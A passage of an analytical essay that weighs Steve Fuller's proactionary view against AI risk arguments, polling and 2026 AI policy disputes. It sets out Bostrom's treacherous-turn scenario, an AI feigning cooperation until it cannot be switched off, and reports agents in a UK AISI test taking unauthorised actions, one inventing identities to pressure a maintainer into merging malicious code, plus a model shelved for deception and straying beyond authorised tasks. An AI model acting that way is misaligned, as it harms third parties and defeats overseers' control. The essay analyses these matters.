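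David and Meredith object that left and right were always divided in this way. On the left, the romantic socialism of William Morris competed with the technocracy of the Fabians, and the young Marx differed from the older, "scientific" one. They find similar differences on the right between nineteenth-century Whigs and Tories. Fuller can accept this, because his forecast begins with those divisions, but he needs to explain why the halves of each side would separate now after disagreeing for 150 years and staying together. He answers that technology can now change human nature. David and Meredith reply that earlier technology also unsettled politics without replacing the divide between left and right. Mass production softened the left's demands for redistribution, and vaccines and better farming refuted the right-wing followers of Malthus.

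David and Meredith's other, more serious objection is that left and right disagree about who gets what, and will do so as long as there isn't enough for everyone. If 3D printers could supply medicine, food and houses to all, they say, politics might become a debate over what humans should turn into. Until then, up-wingers must still decide who pays for an enhancement and who receives it. Fuller and Lipinska's own programme supports the objection, because they propose a "proactionary left" with an equal right to enhancement, which a libertarian up-winger would oppose as redistribution.

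### Up-wing politics in power

Thomas agrees that the up-wing has become a political force but thinks it mainly serves people who are already powerful. Thomas traces this through three ideas popular among technology billionaires. *Hierarchy* ranks people by intelligence. *Exit* is the dream of escaping society's problems and obligations in a space colony or a private jurisdiction. *Scale* makes present suffering look trivial beside trillions of possible future lives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists the precautionary principle among its enemies, along with "tech ethics" and "social responsibility". Thomas concludes that "up" has helped the extreme right rather than transcending left and right.

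This is too sweeping as an account of Fuller and Lipinska, who want collective ownership of genes and an active state. Thomas also cites Fuller's later proposal for a "Republic of Humanity", in which humans, animals and machines would earn political rights by asserting themselves, and infers that anyone not at the top would have no right to exist. Losing political rights is alarming, but it isn't the same as losing the right to live. The paper is still useful as evidence about the realignment. The technology billionaires gained influence through an alliance with President Trump, and by Thomas's account authoritarian politicians won support with nationalism and hostility to immigrants, not with up-wing promises. The libertarians moved closer to power without leaving the right or joining the left's technocrats.

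In *A New Political Compass*, the political scientist Dan Zimmer finds more of a split, with a "tech" faction and a "green" faction within Trump's movement. He quotes Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon complaining that to the technology billionaires "you're just a digital serf". Bannon is a good example of a traditionalist turning on libertarians, as Fuller predicted. But Zimmer treats up and down as a second axis laid over left and right, so two people can agree about extending human life and still oppose each other on taxes. That fits the objection about scarcity much better than a rotation does.

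### Opinion on AI, and votes

AI is a good test of the forecast because, by 2026, Americans argued about it more than any other new technology. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, written for the polling centre AP-NORC, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed that September said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

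Religious and legislative resistance follows the same pattern. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he also opposed the provision and still wants states to be free to go further than federal law.

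All this shows that traditionalists and communitarians can agree about AI, but it doesn't show a new divide, because hardly anyone is on the other side. The vote was 99 to 1, and only 8% in the poll wanted more speed. The encyclical also doesn't match Fuller's description of down-wingers, who remind people of their humble animal origins, because its defence of the human person gives people a special standing. The Church also shared ground with the left on technology and work long before AI, as when Leo XIII wrote an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers in 1891.

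People's opinions on AI's pace also reveal little about their party. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who answered as they did in the AP-NORC survey, 76 out of every 130 people saying "too fast", or 58%, would be Democrats, so guessing party from that answer would be only slightly better than chance. YouGov (2026) found a smaller gap around the end of May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", which would make the share 52%. The difference may come from the pollsters' methods, but if the gap really did widen over the summer, AI was becoming more of an ordinary left-right issue. Labow also found that the parties disagreed more over whether AI policy should limit environmental harm. This counts against the forecast, because respect for nature is supposed to be what unites the down-wingers.

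Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to choose. In Labow's report, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters in that November's midterms opposed building data centres in their communities. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without any view on human limits. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) instead emphasises voters' exhaustion with Trump. None of these surveys shows that opinion on AI predicted how people voted after accounting for their party.

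### The dispute over pacing AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In theory, the heads of AI companies should be model up-wingers, and Amodei himself expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. One of his reasons for slowing down was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

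In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen (2026) explain in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and might let the government block training or releases. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

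David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of complying, but businesses with small custom models could not. He had told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. His position is close to Fuller's preference for compensation over prevention. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

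Sacks argues as a libertarian and Amodei as a technocrat, so their dispute divides the two groups that Fuller expected to unite. Both want the technology but disagree about how far the state should control it. Fuller could not easily reply that Amodei has become a down-winger, because Amodei hopes to abolish most diseases and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticises him for rejecting a pause and wants one as soon as possible.

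The problem with Fuller's axis is that it combines two questions people can answer separately, whether humanity should overcome its natural limits and who must prove what before anyone tries. Zimmer places the Future of Life Institute among mainstream transhumanists, for example, yet in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The old left-right divide explains much of the pacing dispute without this problem. Sacks makes the usual conservative case against regulation, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the familiar left-wing argument that society should not trust an industry to police itself when companies are racing for market share and Amodei's is ahead.

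## What the view implies for advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of Amodei's worry that AI might outpace humans' ability to control it. Fuller answered the book in 2015 and 2016 in two essays for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank Bostrom co-founded. The essays rely on ideas from *The Proactionary Imperative*, though Lipinska did not co-write them.

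Bostrom's argument has five steps.

1. People may build an AI that can improve its own design, and it may become superintelligent before anyone can react.
2. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, however pointless.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.
4. A weak AI with such a goal therefore has reason to cooperate until it is too strong to stop. Bostrom calls the change a "treacherous turn".
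5. So people may get only one chance to give the AI the right goals.

In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. It has no hostility toward people, but it kills everyone because they are in the way and contain useful atoms. Bostrom calls this an existential risk. In the definition that Skeptic magazine quotes, the term covers the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential.

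### Threat or opportunity

Fuller's 2015 essay calls this idea of risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He says Bostrom focuses on preventing the worst consequences and ignores what a superintelligence's radical changes might make possible.

This is unfair to Bostrom. A permanent loss of humanity's potential is itself a lost opportunity, and the largest one possible. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also argued that every second of delay in settling space loses a vast number of possible lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Many people will reject his arithmetic, which gives enormous weight to people who may never exist. But he arrived at caution by weighing the losses on both sides, which Fuller says precautionary thinkers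 fail to do.

### Planning for the day after

Fuller next argues that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. This is plausible for most disasters, and partial catastrophes could matter more if we count only people now alive. A 10% chance of killing half of 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million. Bostrom prioritizes preventing extinction because it would also rule out every later generation.

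But some people survive nuclear wars and droughts partly because these disasters don't seek out survivors. Bostrom's AI would have a reason to act against anyone who might still switch it off, so we can infer little from past disasters about how many people would be left.

Fuller's model for handling catastrophe is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn asked how a country could rebuild after a nuclear war. Fuller describes a war that kills 25–50% of the world's population, and says Kahn wanted people to develop the technology for recovery beforehand. Kahn thought this was politically easier than preventing the war by measures such as unilateral disarmament. Fuller adds that such planning is useful even if the war never comes. He credits it with much of Silicon Valley's wealth and with the internet, which he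 says the military developed in case an attack destroyed the telephone system.

The internet story is about half right. Paul Baran at RAND did design a network to survive a nuclear attack, but the Pentagon agency that built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers. Cold War governments also tried hard to prevent nuclear war through threats of retaliation, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and arms treaties. Fuller says the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms" because the worst never happened, but that doesn't show planning for the aftermath works better than prevention.

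Kahn's book is also a poor guide to a disaster without survivors. Its most famous table runs from 2 million American dead, with economic recovery in one year, to 160 million dead, with recovery in 100 years. The United States then had about 180 million people, so even the worst case leaves some 20 million to rebuild. Kahn did consider something much closer to Bostrom's problem, a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy all human life. He rejected it as a deterrent and concluded that it should not be built, because nobody could control it well enough.

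In 2018 Fuller turned Kahn's approach into a general theory, precipitatory governance, which aims to profit from unavoidable harm as well as mitigate or compensate for it. If the climate is going to warm by two degrees, for example, he would ask which groups, institutions and technologies are unlikely to survive, and treat them as "ripe for entrepreneurial investment now". In his view, the catastrophe would break habits that had blocked better arrangements.

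Applied to AI, this could mean that hospitals and power companies practise working without it, so that a widespread failure does less damage and leaves them with better backup systems. That is sensible whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But people who expect to gain from a disaster have less reason to prevent it. Fuller's example is Halliburton, an American company that rebuilds infrastructure in oil-rich regions after wars. He concedes that destruction is creative only for those "empowered in its wake", and that his position comes close to treating material harm as a failure of imagination.

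Fuller also says that survivors could rebuild quickly, provided that the record of human knowledge remains "relatively intact". He compares them to countries that industrialised late and learned from the pioneers without repeating every step. But those countries could buy machines and hire engineers from the pioneers. West Germany and Japan, which he cites as losers who prospered after the Second World War, had American aid and customers. After a global catastrophe there may be no richer country to help. Fuller admits that the record's survival is "not a trivial assumption", though he thinks digital archives make it more plausible. Those archives need electricity, working computers and people who can read them. An AI that had seized the world's computers would also control the archives.

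### Too weak to destroy ourselves, too strong to fail

Fuller rejects existential risk more directly in a 2016 essay for the IEET. He says humans aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, and that they could recover from their errors. He compares the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however doubtful his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. In both cases, he says, the severity of the outcome makes up for its low probability.

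He gives no evidence for either limit on human powers. People have recovered from every past error, but this is not evidence, because nobody would be around to record an exception. A superintelligence would also not be limited to what its makers could do.

The comparison with Pascal works against someone who demands huge sacrifices over an unsupported probability, but not against ordinary prudence. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the greater the potential damage, the less it should take for people to take a risk seriously. For example, a passenger should take a 1% chance of a crash seriously even if they would ignore a 1% chance of a late flight.

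Not everyone agrees that the probability is tiny. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called the estimate not unreasonable. The newsletter raises the possibility that such talk is hype before a stock market launch, and the estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. But a 10% chance would justify concern even without assigning extinction an infinite penalty.

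In this essay, Fuller recommends "maintainable" designs, which people can easily repair after an unforeseen failure, over "reliable" ones, which are built to withstand every foreseen stress. He borrows the distinction from archaeologists who study hunting weapons. A hunter who can go home and mend a spear may well want a maintainable one, but a hunter facing a charging animal needs a spear that works the first time. Fuller's preference is reasonable for AI systems whose failures leave someone to repair them, but Bostrom's argument concerns a system whose failure might leave no one to do so.

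### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harm, which people can recover from, from ruin, which they can't. A gambler who loses his entire fortune cannot return to the table. They argue that small chances of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each step carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin within *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% chance at each of 100 steps:

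1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

So someone who accepts 100 of these gambles because 1% is small has a 63% chance of losing everything. If the chance is one in 10,000 per step, the total risk reaches 63% after 10,000 steps. They say the usual remedy, learning from experience, fails here because evidence of ruin arrives too late to use.

The possibility of extinction is a serious problem for Fuller, whose gambler has to "lose affordably" and learn from each loss. The book treats risk as acceptable when people can learn from losses and be compensated for them, but both require survivors. Fuller's own conditions therefore rule out gambles that could end the species, and he avoids this conclusion only by denying that any such gamble exists.

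Oddly, Fuller cites Taleb in support of his own view. His 2015 essay uses "antifragility", Taleb's word for the capacity to gain from shocks, to describe how humanity might benefit from catastrophe. But nothing gains from a shock that destroys it. Restaurants as a whole may improve when bad ones close, because the others learn from the failures, but humanity has no other species to pass its lessons to. In *Precaution vs Promethean*, Read names Fuller as an able representative of the "Promethean" side, which embraces the risks of endless growth.

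The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, called the ruin argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute". Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This reasoning fails when every option carries some chance of ruin. In a debate that included More, described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, some participants stressed the existential risk of *not* building AI. If AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, refusing to build it also risks ruin, and comparing two infinite harms gives no basis for choosing. Treating the harm as very large but finite avoids this problem, because people can then choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin.

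The 63% figure also depends on the risk staying the same at every step. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never reaches 2%. Fuller could therefore reply that people might learn from near misses fast enough to make each new system safer than the last, which is a better reply than any in his essays. But the risk could also rise, because more capable systems may be harder to control, so this reply is a reason to check that the risk is falling before taking the next step.

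Finally, the argument applies only where harm could spread and become total. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops, which they would restrict severely, but The NESS calls the biology behind this naive. AI seems a better candidate because copies of one program can run in millions of places with the same fault, and a capable program might work to spread the damage.

### Merging with machines

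Fuller thinks Bostrom separates people from machines too sharply. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks. On his view, being human doesn't require the body of *Homo sapiens*, and the kind of mind that makes people special might do better outside it. People could merge with the machines before the machines replaced them.

Bostrom did consider this in *Superintelligence*, which discusses links between brains and computers and treats copying a human mind into a computer as one of the main routes to superintelligence. His definition of existential risk doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. He would not have to count it as a catastrophe if everybody chose to live as software and flourished, but he would if an AI built to make paperclips wiped out both people and cyborgs.

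Merging with machines might still reduce the danger if it gave people some of the machines' abilities. But it would have to happen in time, and connecting a brain to a computer safely may well be harder than building a powerful AI. A merged mind could also have bad goals.

### Can later generations approve a change for us?

Fuller's last answer is that people adapt. He draws on the history of technology to argue that the main existential risk is "adaptive preference formation" rather than annihilation. People come to want the world they think most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. In his view, the success of a radical change then depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, come to see it as positive. He had made the same argument in 2014 about the car, which later generations prized despite its fumes.

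The philosopher Jon Elster made adaptive preferences well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he treats them as a reason to distrust contentment as evidence of well-being. The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour, but his contentment doesn't show that he is better off without them. The same doubt would apply if AI made all important decisions and kept people comfortable, much as people keep pets. Children born into that world might like it, even if they had lost the abilities their grandparents valued most. Their approval would be real, but it would not settle whether the change was good.

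Adaptation also gives no reason to prefer innovation to restraint. If people come to like whatever world they grow up in, a generation that grows up without superintelligence would like its world too. Those who live through the change may never adapt. Fuller concedes at the end of the 2015 essay that people who don't survive the transition, or who formed their values before it, need not see it as a success. These people haven't consented to the change, and their grandchildren can't consent for them. At most, later approval is a reason not to let the first generation's fears decide everything.

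### Fuller and More since ChatGPT

Fuller returned to the subject in a short contribution to *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a collection of responses to ChatGPT. He mainly advises people to give up their bias against minds made of silicon and "raise their game". He expects AI to take over routine work in law, medicine and universities. He doesn't mention Bostrom or the proactionary principle.

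In 2016 Fuller said that people could not build anything capable of killing everyone. He later softened this a little, allowing that AI could put the whole species at risk if it became closely integrated into enough of human life. He didn't expect this to happen because the market, except perhaps in China, contained many different systems. This argument is much better than his earlier one about human weakness, since varied systems are less likely to fail together. But it depends on how varied the systems are, and companies that train similar models on similar data may produce similar faults.

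Fuller also said that a global catastrophe would be no reason to credit AI with superintelligence, because its designers' error might be the cause. He may be right that "superintelligence" would be the wrong word. But Bostrom's argument is itself about designers' errors, and people need protection from a badly designed system whether or not it is superintelligent.

More addressed AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. According to Wood's *The rise of AI* (2023), the essay lists eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself, and multiplies their probabilities. If each condition has a 50% chance, the probability of a catastrophe is only about 0.4%, but at 90% each it is 43%. Multiplying is also valid only if the conditions are independent, and an AI that can improve itself is probably harder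 to control. Wood objects that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, whose probabilities add up.

More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had instead presented his own list of obstacles to disaster. He agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, though not for the single scenario he had in mind. He also denied wanting AI without safety measures. He would hold its makers liable for damage and use insurance and product recalls, but he opposes a central AI regulator and cites American nuclear regulation as a warning. More has continued to write about advanced AI, including in a 2025 post, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

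Liability works well for many AI harms, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. This incentive weakens as the damage grows, since a company can't lose more than it owns, and no court would exist after human extinction to enforce liability. Wood similarly would let people learn from local failures but regulate differently where failure could be global.

### Two cases from 2026

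Fuller's book and essays came before the AI systems of 2026, so this section applies his view to events he had not seen. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave seven models a difficult hacking exercise on simulated networks. It left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

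In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this problem.

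The episode supports Fuller's claim that people learn things in the real world that they miss in laboratories. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell the models to leave real people alone, and it learned that it was. The loss was also bearable. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin between success and failure was small and human vigilance made the difference. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it only on the 28th, through general monitoring not designed for the test.

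Once AISI knew what to look for, it could study the behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. So even if testers need to learn some things in the real world, they shouldn't necessarily do all their testing there. They can limit internet access, watch each run as it happens, and use simulations to measure a danger that a live test has revealed.

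The second case, an example of restraint, is OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

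This is the kind of case that a proactionary rule requires. OpenAI had evidence about a particular model and delayed it, without waiting for proof of disaster or giving up on AI. Little was lost through the delay, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But OpenAI could make the case only because it had run the tests. If the law put the burden of proof on outsiders who wanted to stop a release, they would need access to the model or to the company's results, and a developer that wanted to release the model would have a strong incentive to withhold both.
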